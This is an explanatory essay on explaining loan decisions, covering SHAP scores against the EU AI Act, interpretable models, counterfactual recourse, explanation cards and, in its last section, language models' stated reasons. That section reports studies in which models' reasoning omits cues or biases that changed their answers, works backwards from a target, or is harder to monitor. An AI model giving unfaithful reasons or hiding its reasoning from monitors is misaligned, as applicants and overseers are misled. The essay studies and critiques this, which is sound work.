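The researchers rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether it includes only features that influenced the output, whether similar cases get similar explanations, and whether the explanation is short. ChatGPT produced the initial ratings, and the researchers checked them against the literature and changed every one. They also read the Act to decide which properties each provision requires, giving full weight to mandatory properties and less to optional or partial ones. The weighted ratings add up to a score between 0 and 1.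 Before scoring, the researchers excluded methods of the wrong kind, so a method that can only explain single cases gets no score for documentation of the whole system.

| Provision | SHAP | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Article 86, explanations for affected persons | 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 |
| Articles 13 and 14, instructions for use and human oversight | 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV, technical documentation | 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 |

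Anchors produces a short if-then rule that fits the case, chosen so that most other cases it covers get the same result. RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to build sets of if-then rules. LIME did badly, with the lowest possible rating for stability. The researchers' formula would give LIME 0.40 under Article 86.

Sovrano and colleagues say, with good reason, that the scores are not proof of compliance. The ratings are expert judgements that are meaningful only in comparison with the other nine methods, so SHAP's 0.80 means it rated best in this group, not that it is 80 percent compliant. The totals match the result of dividing each rating by five, so a method with none of the required properties would still score 0.20. The ranking held when the researchers varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but this test did not vary the ratings.

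A method's rating also can't account for how a bank uses it. SHAP received full marks for including only features that matter and leaving out none. All three rows of the reference table would share those marks, even though each gives a different main reason. Article 86 also requires the deployer to explain what part the system played in the procedure. If a loan officer glanced at the score but refused the loan because of something else in the file, even perfect SHAP values wouldn't explain the refusal.

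The 0.84 for Articles 13 and 14 is the easiest figure to misread. Those articles require both help with interpreting outputs, which SHAP can supply, and warnings, which SHAP values don't contain. A software firm could attach SHAP values to every score and still be in breach for not warning about the problem with short credit histories.

### Models that need no separate explanation

Sovrano and colleagues left out models simple enough to read directly, so their ranking can't show whether a bank would do better with such a model. Many critics of attribution methods think it would. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called for high-stakes decisions to use models that people can understand, instead of opaque models explained after the fact. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) restates the argument. An explanation built by a separate procedure is an approximation of the model.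 It can change a great deal when the input changes a little, and a person who disputes it is disputing the approximation, not the model used to refuse her.

The three-term formula avoids that problem. The bank can print it, and the applicant can put in her own numbers and see that 350 is right. She can also try out any change without asking what a contribution means. Lundberg and Lee agree about this case: "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself."

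A readable model still leaves some difficulties. The reference table used a very simple model and still produced three main reasons, so a bank that has to pick one for a letter faces the same choice. A readable formula may also be just as wrong about people with short histories as an unreadable one.

There are also models in between. One option is to allow a curve for each feature and a few pairs of features that act together, and to show people the curves. Nair and colleagues discuss another option, requiring that the model never mark anyone down for an improvement, such as a higher income. That would spare the applicant nasty surprises, but it doesn't guarantee her a gain. Under the "both needed" rule, for example, a higher income never counts against her, but it doesn't help her on its own.

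The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee wrote in 2017 that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large data sets, but they were describing the field in general and gave no figure for lending. Leonelli gives no figures for the other side. A single figure would not settle the matter, because the accuracy lost depends on how strongly the features interact in the population a bank serves.

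Traditional scorecards start from one fixed value for each band of credit file age, and a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov shows how this can fail. They designed it so that a young file raises the risk of default for people who use little credit and lowers it for people who use a lot. Among the records where file age made a real difference, the fixed value matched the direction of the effect only 28 percent of the time. Because the researchers chose this pattern themselves, the result isn't evidence that real borrowers behave that way or that a real scorecard would lose much accuracy overall.

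A bank can measure how much accuracy it would lose by using a simple model instead of a complex one. It can fit both to the same old loans and compare their errors on loans that neither has seen, both overall and for groups such as people with short credit histories. If the difference is small, the case for the complex model is weak, because it adds little accuracy and is harder to explain. If the simple model refuses many more good borrowers, those people would benefit from the complex one, even if the reasons for its decisions are harder to give.

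Loan applications suit this comparison well because they consist of a modest number of figures in a table. Leonelli argues that the choice has largely gone for systems that have to read letters or hold a conversation, because "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree" (an LLM is a large language model, the kind behind chatbots).

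## Describing what would have changed the decision

A refused applicant can't always work out what to do next from feature contributions. When a bank requires both an adequate income and an adequate history, each can have a contribution of −50 even though she would still be refused if she improved only one. A counterfactual avoids this problem because whoever produces it has run the changed application through the model and seen it pass.

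*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explaining a decision to people by describing what would have changed it. In the paper's example, a lender turns down someone who earns £30,000 and tells him it would have offered him the loan if he had earned £45,000.

### Searching for the nearest change

An income of a million would also have got him the loan, but it would be useless to tell him so. The usual approach is to look for the changed application *x′* that is closest to the real one, *x*:

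minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x) and x′ in A

Here *f* is the bank's rule, *d* measures distance, and *A* is the set of applications the bank allows the search to consider. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) describes two kinds of limits on *A*. The application must be plausible, meaning it looks like one a real person might submit, and the changes must be feasible, meaning the applicant could make them, which excludes lowering their age.

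Wachter and colleagues search by minimising a single quantity:

λ · ( s(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′)

where s(x′) is the score of the changed application and y′ is the target, which is 400 for the invented bank. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises moving far from the real application. The computer starts with random values for *x′*, adjusts them until the total stops shrinking, then raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target.

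Nobody needs a computer for the three-term formula. The applicant scored 350, so she needs 50 more points, and any of these changes would supply them:

- using 45 percent of her credit limit instead of 70
- earning 52.5 thousand instead of 40
- having eight years of credit history instead of three

Mixtures work too, such as an income of 45 thousand with 55 percent of the limit in use.

### The bank chooses what counts as near

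Each of these three changes brings the score to exactly 400, so they are equally good under the formula. To call one the nearest, the bank has to decide how many years of history count as the same distance as a thousand in income. The table shows three ways to decide this, using invented figures for the spread and the months.

| Unit of distance | Income up 12.5 thousand | History up 5 years | Credit use down 25 points | Nearest change |
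|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers | 12.5 | 5 | 25 | History |
| Typical spread among applicants (20 thousand, 2 years, 20 points) | 0.625 | 2.5 | 1.25 | Income |
| Months the change would take her | 36 | 60 | 10 | Credit use |

The middle row is close to what Wachter and colleagues recommend. They divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the typical gap between a person's value and the median. This tends to change few features, so the resulting explanation is short.

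The choice of distance measure affected the changes suggested for a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. One Black student had an earlier grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28. With raw distances, the search produced a grade average of 5.3, which is far outside the normal range. With scaled distances, it left the grade average unchanged and produced an exam score of 33.5. Both results also changed the student's race to white, which is useless as advice but shows that the network's predictions depended on race.

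Scaling by spread has its own problem, which is that it doesn't measure how hard a change is for the applicant. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that it might equate a year in a job with 5,000 dollars of income in one lender's records and 10,000 dollars in a competitor's. They would prefer to measure the money, effort or time a change takes, as in the last row of the table, but these differ from person to person and the bank rarely knows them.

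The bank also decides which changes to allow. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs they can act on. For models that add up weighted features, the paper's software either finds the easiest permitted change or proves that none exists. It can also list several alternatives. The man with an income of 10 thousand, three years of history and no credit in use scored 370. If he lives on a fixed pension and the bank treats history as something he can't act on, the software would correctly report that he has no recourse. He could read the whole formula and still find nothing he can change, which is why Ustun and colleagues insist that transparency does not guarantee recourse.

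These choices give the bank some power over the applicant. Barocas and colleagues describe a lender that tells an applicant how to qualify for a high-interest loan, perhaps because it earns more from one, but not that a different change would qualify her for a cheaper loan. A counterfactual that includes only what is easy to change can also hide that the decision depended mostly on something she can't change.

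Even a well-meaning bank can pick the wrong change. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos asked people to act as career counsellors for students whom a computer program had rejected for internships. Participants chose courses for each student to take before reapplying, with the aim of getting the student accepted as quickly as possible. Each participant saw a counterfactual for some students and a list of the skills that had counted most for others. Acceptance rates were about the same. But when the timetable, which the program had no data on, made the recommended courses slow to complete, students were accepted later if their counsellor had seen a counterfactual. Showing two counterfactuals raised the acceptance rate but did not remove the delay. The task was artificial, but banks also lack information about applicants'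 circumstances, such as their childcare and rent.

### Why lawyers liked the idea

Wachter and colleagues, who had denied that the GDPR creates a right to an explanation, expected companies to protect their trade secrets and doubted that anyone could explain to a layperson how a large model works inside. A counterfactual avoids both difficulties because the bank can write one without disclosing its formula and the applicant can understand it without knowing what a model is. Even the small network for law students had 941 weights, but a counterfactual for it can be a single sentence, such as "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score."

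Counterfactuals also place little burden on companies. Wachter and colleagues worried that a law requiring firms to explain a model's internal logic to ordinary people could effectively ban many standard models. They suggested giving counterfactuals for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not a person had been involved in the decision. The Court of Justice later suggested a similar explanation in CK's case, but did not say how many changes a company must mention.

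Barocas and colleagues warn that one counterfactual may not suit the applicant, but several can reveal the model. Suppose the bank sent her all three changes, along with her score and the cutoff. If she knew that the model was a weighted sum, she could work out the whole formula, just as she could from her three feature contributions, so a bank that wants to keep its formula secret has a reason to send only one change.

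### Three things a reader assumes

A counterfactual guarantees very little, though people naturally read more into it. The basic requirement, which *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) calls "weak validity", is that putting the new values into the person's original data changes the result.

In their paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old who earns 50,000 dollars a year and has 4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and suggests raising her balance to 14,000. She plans to increase her income to 55,000, save 5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that a balance above 14,000 would also be fine, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older and earning more. She may also assume that people like her would get the same advice.

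Under the three-term formula, cutting credit use by more than the recommended amount is always safe, because every further drop adds points. The other two assumptions are less reliable. The nearest accepted application is on the edge of acceptance, so if the applicant gets down to 45 percent but loses a thousand of income, she scores 396 and the bank refuses her again. The same cut of 25 percentage points would fail for a neighbour who differs only in having an income of 39 thousand. The bank could fix this by building a margin into its advice. At 40 percent she would score 410, and her income could fall to 37.5 thousand before the advice failed.

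With a complex model, a margin may not help. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which splits the range of a feature at different points, so the areas of acceptance and refusal can be irregular and intermixed. Günther and colleagues show this with a forest of 20 trees that predicts whether people in California have a high income. In their illustration, working longer hours than the counterfactual recommends makes the prediction unfavourable again. Small changes near the recommended values have the same effect, and the recommended change fails for someone whose starting hours are slightly different.

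Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that learns that people with two to four years in their job are good borrowers, but people with five or more are not. An applicant who needs more time in her job could then wait too long to reapply.

The person who receives the letter can't tell whether the bank's model behaves like the simple formula or like the patchwork, because the same sentence would be true of both.

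### Changing one thing in life changes others

The search can change credit use while holding everything else fixed, but people usually can't. If the applicant takes a year to pay down her card, she will have four years of credit history instead of three, which adds 10 points. She will then need to reduce her credit use only to 50 percent, so the target in the letter was lower than necessary.

She can also reach 45 percent and still be refused. Suppose she owes 7,000 on a total limit of 10,000. She repays 2,500, which brings her to exactly 45 percent, and then closes the card she has paid off, which seems reasonable. If that card had a limit of 3,000, she now owes 4,500 on a limit of 7,000, or 64 percent. Her score is about 361, and the bank refuses her again.

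Karimi and colleagues work through a similar case. A lender adds a person's salary to five times their bank balance and requires a total of 225,000 dollars. An applicant with a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 25,000 has a total of 200,000. The usual search would recommend a raise of 25,000 or another 5,000 in savings. But if people in his position save 30 percent of their salary, a raise of 10,000 is enough, because it also adds 3,000 to his balance and brings the total to 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. In their other example, a farming team moves a rice paddy uphill because a counterfactual recommends more altitude, but the higher site is also colder, so the predicted yield may not change.

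To take such effects into account, the bank needs a causal model, which describes which things in life change which others. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causes out, arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and that a person checking her file for mistakes can reasonably treat each entry as separate. Their argument is good if the 70 percent belongs to somebody else's account, but weak if she is about to spend a year paying off a card.

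The bank's model may also change during that year. Two models can be about equally accurate and still disagree about her, so *ElliCE* (2026) presents a method for seeking changes she could make that would work under a range of good models. The advice can also stop working because people follow it. If thousands of applicants borrowed from relatives to clear their cards a week before applying, low credit use would stop predicting repayment, and the next version of the model would give it less weight.

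König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) simulated this effect in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*. In one setting, based on real data about college grades, the acceptance rate of people who had followed the counterfactual advice fell by nearly 80 percent once the model had learned from their new data. The researchers had designed this setting so that the advice favoured a feature that reflects ability without causing it, so the figure shows how severe the effect can be, not how common it is. Advice that targeted only the causes of ability kept working.

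Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues had in mind a legal remedy that would treat a counterfactual as a promise, which the lender would have to honour even if the model had changed. This would protect the applicant, but a bank would probably want the promise to expire, since the new model might score her lower for good reason.

### An explanation with its conditions attached

A less drastic remedy is for the provider to supply an explanation card that states in plain words where the advice holds. Günther and colleagues illustrate it with a decision tree trained on South German Credit, an old set of loan records with amounts in Deutschmarks (DM).

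The applicant on their card has no savings. The advice is to open a savings account and put in 100 DM. The card then sets out how far she can rely on it:

| Reader's question | Answer on the card |
|---|---|
| Is more than 100 DM also fine? | Yes |
| What would spoil the advice? | Opening a checking account |
| What makes no difference? | Her housing and any other credits |
| What else might matter? | Changes in her job or number of dependants, among other things |
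| Who gets the same advice? | Similar applicants under 26.5 years old with no checking account and savings below 100 DM |

The condition about checking accounts shows why the card is useful. Someone who goes to a bank to open a savings account might well open a checking account on the same visit, and without the card she would not know that this could lose her the loan. The line about jobs and dependants is less helpful because it doesn't tell her which changes would put the loan at risk.

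A decision tree makes these conditions easy to find. The provider runs the changed application through the tree's yes-or-no questions to see which group it ends up in. Each answer sets a limit, such as savings above 100 DM, and everyone within all the limits gets the loan. Other refused applicants should get the same advice if the same change would bring them within those limits. The odd figure of 26.5 years is presumably an age at which the tree splits applicants.

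The advice on a second card, which concerns predicted income, is to get a master's degree and work 32 hours a week. This advice holds only if the person's education stops at a master's, and few people would guess that a doctorate might invalidate it.

For the invented bank, a card could be short:

> You would have received the loan if you had used 40 percent or less of your credit limit. This holds as long as your income stays at 37,500 or more and your credit history does not get shorter. Closing a card can raise the percentage you use. If we change our formula, this advice may no longer apply.

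The last two sentences go beyond the published loan card, which does not cover retraining and mentions the side effects of following the advice only in general terms.

Günther and colleagues also designed a card for SHAP, for a doctor who wants to understand a prediction of heart disease. The card describes the group of similar patients it applies to, including their age range and blood pressure, and plots each feature's contributions within that group. Two dotted lines on each plot mark the largest and smallest change in the prediction when only that feature varies. The doctor should use the plot to estimate the effect of age, for example, only if the lines are close together.

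### What supports the cards

Günther and colleagues had already found in 2025 that a single counterfactual point reveals almost nothing about a complex model's other decisions, while one that comes with a region is always informative, meaning it rules out some possible patterns of scores. They extended this result to the conditions on the cards. If the model can be any continuous function with scores between 0 and 1, a counterfactual is informative if it has either a region around it in which the decision stays favourable or a region around the original applicant in which the same change works, and uninformative if it has neither.

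A flexible model can pass through one known point and still give any scores to a finite number of other people. But if everyone in a region gets the loan, some of the people we draw at random may fall inside it, and the model must approve them. Knowing only that a larger change in the same direction also gets the loan doesn't help, because those changes form a line, and the chance that a randomly drawn person lies exactly on a line is zero.

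The theorem doesn't require the region to be large. A card could pass the mathematical test with advice that holds only for incomes between 39,999 and 40,001, so the provider has to state the limits and let the applicant judge whether she can stay within them.

Nobody has yet reported a test of the cards on people, which Günther and colleagues leave to future work. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest evidence, from a study in which 252 American adults received mock loan refusals. Some participants saw a single set of values that would have led to approval, while others saw a range for each feature within which approval was certain. They then answered 12 questions, such as which change would get an application approved and whether a new application would succeed. People who saw ranges got 9.24 right on average, against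 5.46 for those who saw single values. Presenting the explanation as a table, a sentence or a drawing made no significant difference to their understanding.

Of the 125 people who saw single values, 45 said they had assumed that an application close to those values was good enough, which is the mistake a card should prevent. Part of the ranges' advantage came from the test's design, because the ranges contained answers that the single values did not. The participants also never had to follow the advice in their own lives. Still, the study suggests that ordinary readers can use the extra information, and it gives no sign that ranges confuse them.

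### A warning about the explanation

The conditions on a card are a kind of warning about the explanation rather than the decision. The applicant can learn from the invented bank's card when the advice about her credit use would stop working, but not that scores for people with three years of history are often wrong.

A provider can also work out the limits on a card from the model alone, without knowing which borrowers repaid. Günther and colleagues argue that cards could help providers meet Article 13 of the AI Act, partly because knowing an explanation's limits helps deployers better understand the system's performance. That seems right for Article 13's items on interpreting output, but a card cannot replace the information required on accuracy and risk, because a provider could fill in every line correctly for a model that refuses half the good borrowers.

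## Reasons stated by language models

The usual methods for explaining a complex credit model involve running it many times, but a large language model can write a fluent reason for a decision in seconds. Organisations already use such models to screen, summarise and recommend in decisions about people, and *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) notes their growing use in recruitment.

Suppose the invented bank replaces its formula with a language model that reads the applicant's whole file, including a letter she wrote about herself, and returns "approve" or "refuse". The model returns "refuse". When a loan officer types "Why?", it outputs "The applicant is using 70 percent of her credit limit, which suggests financial strain." The bank could paste that sentence into its refusal letter, but her credit use may have had little to do with the refusal.

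### Before the answer, after it, or inside the model

A language model writes text one small piece at a time and calculates each piece from all the text before it. If it has already written "refuse" when the officer asks why, the reason it then gives can't have influenced the refusal. The model calculates that reason afresh from the file, the question and the word "refuse". The reason may still be accurate, because the 70 percent could have caused both the refusal and the stated reason. But the model could have given an equally fluent reason if something else had caused the refusal.

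The model can instead write out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before its answer. It then calculates the answer from a text that includes the reasoning, so the reasoning can influence the answer, though it doesn't have to. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls reasoning post-hoc if the conclusion was already settled when the model wrote the reasoning, which can happen even when the reasoning appears before the answer. *Reasoning models*, which developers train to reason at length, keep this text separate from the answer meant for the reader.

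Researchers can measure a model's internal processing without relying on what the model writes about itself. They record the numbers inside the model as it produces an answer, alter some of them and observe whether the answer changes.

A bank can also let one model decide and have a language model write only the letter. In an example from *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 received SHAP values for another model's refusal. It named the length of the loan as the main reason, which was 48 months compared with about 18 among approved applicants. This reason also came after the decision, but the researchers could check it against the SHAP values, and its figures, signs and ranking were correct. The letter also advised the applicant that a much shorter loan would be the most effective change. SHAP values don't establish that, so the bank would have to run the shorter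 loan through the model before giving that advice.

### Planting a cue

Without a measurement to compare with, researchers test stated reasoning by planting an influence and looking for a mention of it:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with an added cue that points to a different answer, such as a professor's opinion.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer switches to the one in the cue.
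4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the cue.

The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they added cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the models' reasoning didn't mention them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later cases in which a model wrote that it saw no hints in the question, although a hint had changed its answer.

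Scoring takes some judgement. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses clinical questions that include cues such as what colleagues think or what the patient believes. Its graders must distinguish reasoning in which the cue swayed the answer from reasoning that reached the answer on clinical grounds and cited the cue only as a check.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the cue. This is partly right, because any short account leaves things out, and the stated steps may have contributed to the answer. But some omissions matter more than others. If the explanation leaves out the influence of an applicant's religion, it lacks the part she most needs.

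### Altering the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues developed a different test in 2023. They changed the reasoning a model had written and observed whether its answer changed too. Their model had 175 billion parameters, and they collected 100 samples of its reasoning for each problem in eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

In one experiment, researchers cut a language model's reasoning short after each sentence and asked it for an answer. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, but more than 60 percent of the time on algebra word problems.

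In another version, the researchers planted a mistake in the reasoning. One problem stated that 30 percent of people own a television and 24 percent of those own at least four, and asked what percentage of all people own at least four. The original reasoning correctly arrived at 7.2 percent. When the researchers changed the 24 to 20 partway through, the model calculated 6 percent, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67 percent. Its answer in this case therefore depended on the written steps.

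Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions what the measure captures. A model that can answer an easy question immediately will give the same answer with or without its reasoning, so a low faithfulness score may partly reflect ability. This is little comfort to a loan applicant, because judging a loan file doesn't require the model to write out a long calculation. The task may well resemble the science questions more than the algebra, although the experiments didn't test this.

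*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) combines the two tests. It examined 100 examples with a cue, including 37 in which the model would have chosen the cued answer anyway. With the cue, far fewer reasoning steps affected the answer, even in those 37. The number of steps stayed about the same, so a reader could not have detected the change from the length of the reasoning.

### Rates for reasoning models

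Reasoning models also often leave out what influenced their answers, although researchers had hoped they would do better. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, planted six types of cue in multiple-choice questions. Young reports that when a cue influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25 percent of the time, and that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39 percent of the time. Reasoning that left out the cue was, on average, longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

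Young then tested twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions. The rates ran from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, so the 2025 figures don't hold for all such models. The rates also depend on the grader, since three ways of scoring the same cases produced rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

These rates are for the reasoning, which an applicant would probably never see. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the wrong answer that the cue suggested, and searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words connected with the cue.

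| Where the cue appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

In about two-thirds of the cases, someone who read only the answer would have found no trace of the cue. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B contained any. The word search misses paraphrases and counts any appearance of "professor", and some models may have chosen the wrong answer without the cue's help. Still, these faults alone can't explain such a large gap between the two texts.

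A loan file differs from an exam question because what influences the model may be inside a document. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models ...*, tested this with 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They gave the models cues about a user's preference, such as a political leaning. Some cues stated the preference directly, and others left the model to infer it from emails or browsing history. When an answer followed the preference, every model's reasoning mentioned the decision to follow it less often if the cue was indirect, or if it came from a retrieved document instead of the user's message. The gap between message and document ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. The cues concerned the user, not an applicant, so the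 study is only indirect evidence about credit files.

Reports on the newest commercial models give little reason to expect an improvement. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, though OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is unusually able to control what it writes while reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. None of these documents reports how often these behaviors occur in decisions about people.

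### One debt ratio, two verdicts

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on decisions about job interviews, loans and university places. A separate language model proposed traits that might affect the decisions and rewrote each application in two versions, one that emphasised the trait and one that removed or reversed it.

In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4 received two loan applications that were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. It refused one, reasoning that the debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable problem, and approved the other, reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It did not cite religion as a reason for either decision.

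A single pair of applications that differ only in religion proves little, because a language model can give different answers to the same application. Arcuschin and colleagues compared the model's decisions across 2,500 applications and counted how often changing the religion flipped the decision in each direction. Random variation should produce about equal numbers of flips in each direction. Instead, the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 93 applications. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision flipped.

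The researchers counted a trait as unmentioned if the reasoning cited it in at most 30 percent of such cases. For loans, they found these effects:

| Who gained | Models affected, of seven | Shift in approvals, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Religious minorities | 1 | 3.7 |
| People who seemed proficient in English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| People who wrote formally | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |

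In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, again without citing gender or race. Every gender effect in the study favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. This pattern is unlikely to hold everywhere. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* reviews studies that disagree about the direction of the bias and suggests that it may depend on how the employer frames the task and words the job description.

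To check their method, the researchers gave one model secret instructions to be biased. The method detected 85 percent of the hidden biases and correctly excluded every bias the model stated openly. But the loan files were synthetic, the models date from 2025, and a rewritten file may differ from the original in more than the intended trait. The statistical tests were strict, though, and Arcuschin and colleagues regard the effects they found in hiring as lower bounds.

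A model's reasoning can also mention a factor without acknowledging that it influenced the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning often mentioned applicants' backgrounds, and in loan cases it called them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The researchers counted such dismissals as mentions, so reasoning that denied a real influence could still pass their test.

*Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) found a more visible fault. It tested 47 models on medical questions with one added sentence about equity. Some responses then gave the patient a demographic trait that the question hadn't stated, and in a small share of these cases the model switched to a wrong answer. A doctor could catch the added trait by checking the model's reasoning against the patient's notes, whereas checking the refused applicant's letter against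 her file wouldn't reveal an influence that the letter omits.

### Tracing one answer inside the model

In principle, measuring the model's internal processing could reveal such an influence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced single answers inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They trained a second, more readable model, with 30 million components, to imitate part of the original. Researchers also call these components features, but here the word refers to internal patterns that often correspond to a concept, such as Texas, rather than to inputs such as income.

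For one prompt at a time, the method produces a graph showing which internal features influenced which others. In one example, Claude was given an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and completed it with "Austin". The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California. The answer changed to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the Texas step was real.

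They also found a case in which the model's written reasoning worked backwards from a target answer. The model made up an intermediate value that would lead to that answer, but the written steps looked like an ordinary calculation.

The same method might show whether internal features for religion contributed to the output "refuse" in the refused applicant's case, and whether suppressing them changed the decision. The bank would need access to the model's internal numbers, which it lacks if it only rents the model from a supplier. Someone would also have to train the imitation model, then label and group its features by hand. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured a small fraction of what the model did. Each graph contains errors that nobody can interpret, where the imitation differs from the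 original. It also takes as given how the original model moves information from one part of the text to another. The success rate may be lower for a loan file, which is much longer than a sentence about Dallas.

Complete explanations are still not a priority in 2026. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic over the past year, towards work that can help with safety within months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words. It is therefore more realistic for a bank to ask a narrow question, such as "Did religion affect this refusal?", than to ask for a complete explanation.

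*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) studied mortgage decisions by Gemma 3 12B and found no significant difference in approvals between applicants with typically Black and typically White names, although it reports latent bias inside the model. A racial association inside the model doesn't establish that the association affected a particular decision. Testing that requires intervening on the association and checking whether the decision changes.

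### Is the stated reason the procedure "actually applied"?

A bank that wanted to send applicants the model's own reasons could argue like this:

1. The law entitles the applicant to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.
2. The model's stated reason is intelligible.
3. The stated reason is an account of the procedure that the model applied.
4. Therefore, sending her the stated reason fulfils the duty.

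The first premise is the standard the Court of Justice set in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and it holds where software alone made the decision. The second premise is the strongest part of the argument, because a language model can write the kind of short, plain paragraph the judges wanted. The bank couldn't send the model's raw reasoning instead, because it can run to thousands of words and would be about as unhelpful as a complex formula.

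The argument fails at the third premise, because a reason written after the decision is a new calculation. The bank might defend the premise by pointing out that the same model produced both the decision and the reason, but producing a refusal doesn't give the model a record of what caused it.

A better defence is that reasoning written before the answer is part of the procedure. That was largely true for the algebra problems but largely untrue for the science questions, so the bank would have to find out which of the two its loan files resemble. Even reasoning that affected the answer can omit another factor that affected it. The judges require that the applicant be able to understand which of her data were used in the decision. A letter that names her debt but omits her religion fails that requirement if her religion changed the decision.

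The measured effects are small. A shift of 3.7 percentage points means that religion made no difference for most applicants, and many stated reasons may be accurate. But neither the bank nor the applicant can tell from the wording which ones are, so a bank that sends a reason unchecked is vouching for it without knowing whether it is true.

The bank could check the reason in its letter by running the file repeatedly with the credit use lowered to 45 percent, and again with the sentence about religion removed. If only the first change turned refusals into approvals, the bank would have good grounds for its letter. The evidence would come from the reruns, and the language model would only supply the wording. Repeated runs might also show that the model approves the unchanged file three times in ten. An honest account of the procedure would then have to mention chance. It would be simpler to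 let the three-term formula decide and have the language model write the letter from the formula's figures.

### Loan officers rationalise too

Defenders of stated reasons can reply that people's explanations are no more reliable. A loan officer may refuse an applicant out of prejudice, write "high credit use" in the file and sincerely believe that was the reason. Courts and regulators accept officials' reasons without examining the brain processes behind them, so it seems unfair to demand more of a machine.

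A fluent, confident reason is weak evidence of what caused a decision, whether it comes from a person or a language model. Researchers who suspect employers of discrimination send them paired applications that differ only in the name, and Arcuschin and colleagues did essentially the same with language models. American credit law also sets the same standard for refusals by people and by programs.

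A bank can test a model for religious bias more easily than it can test a loan officer. It can run 2,500 altered files through the model, which retains nothing from the originals, whereas an officer would soon notice the same application coming back with a different religion. The bank therefore has much less excuse for not knowing about bias in a model. It also has more reason to look, because several banks may use the same model to judge every applicant. Loan officers differ in their prejudices, so an applicant refused by one may do better with another.

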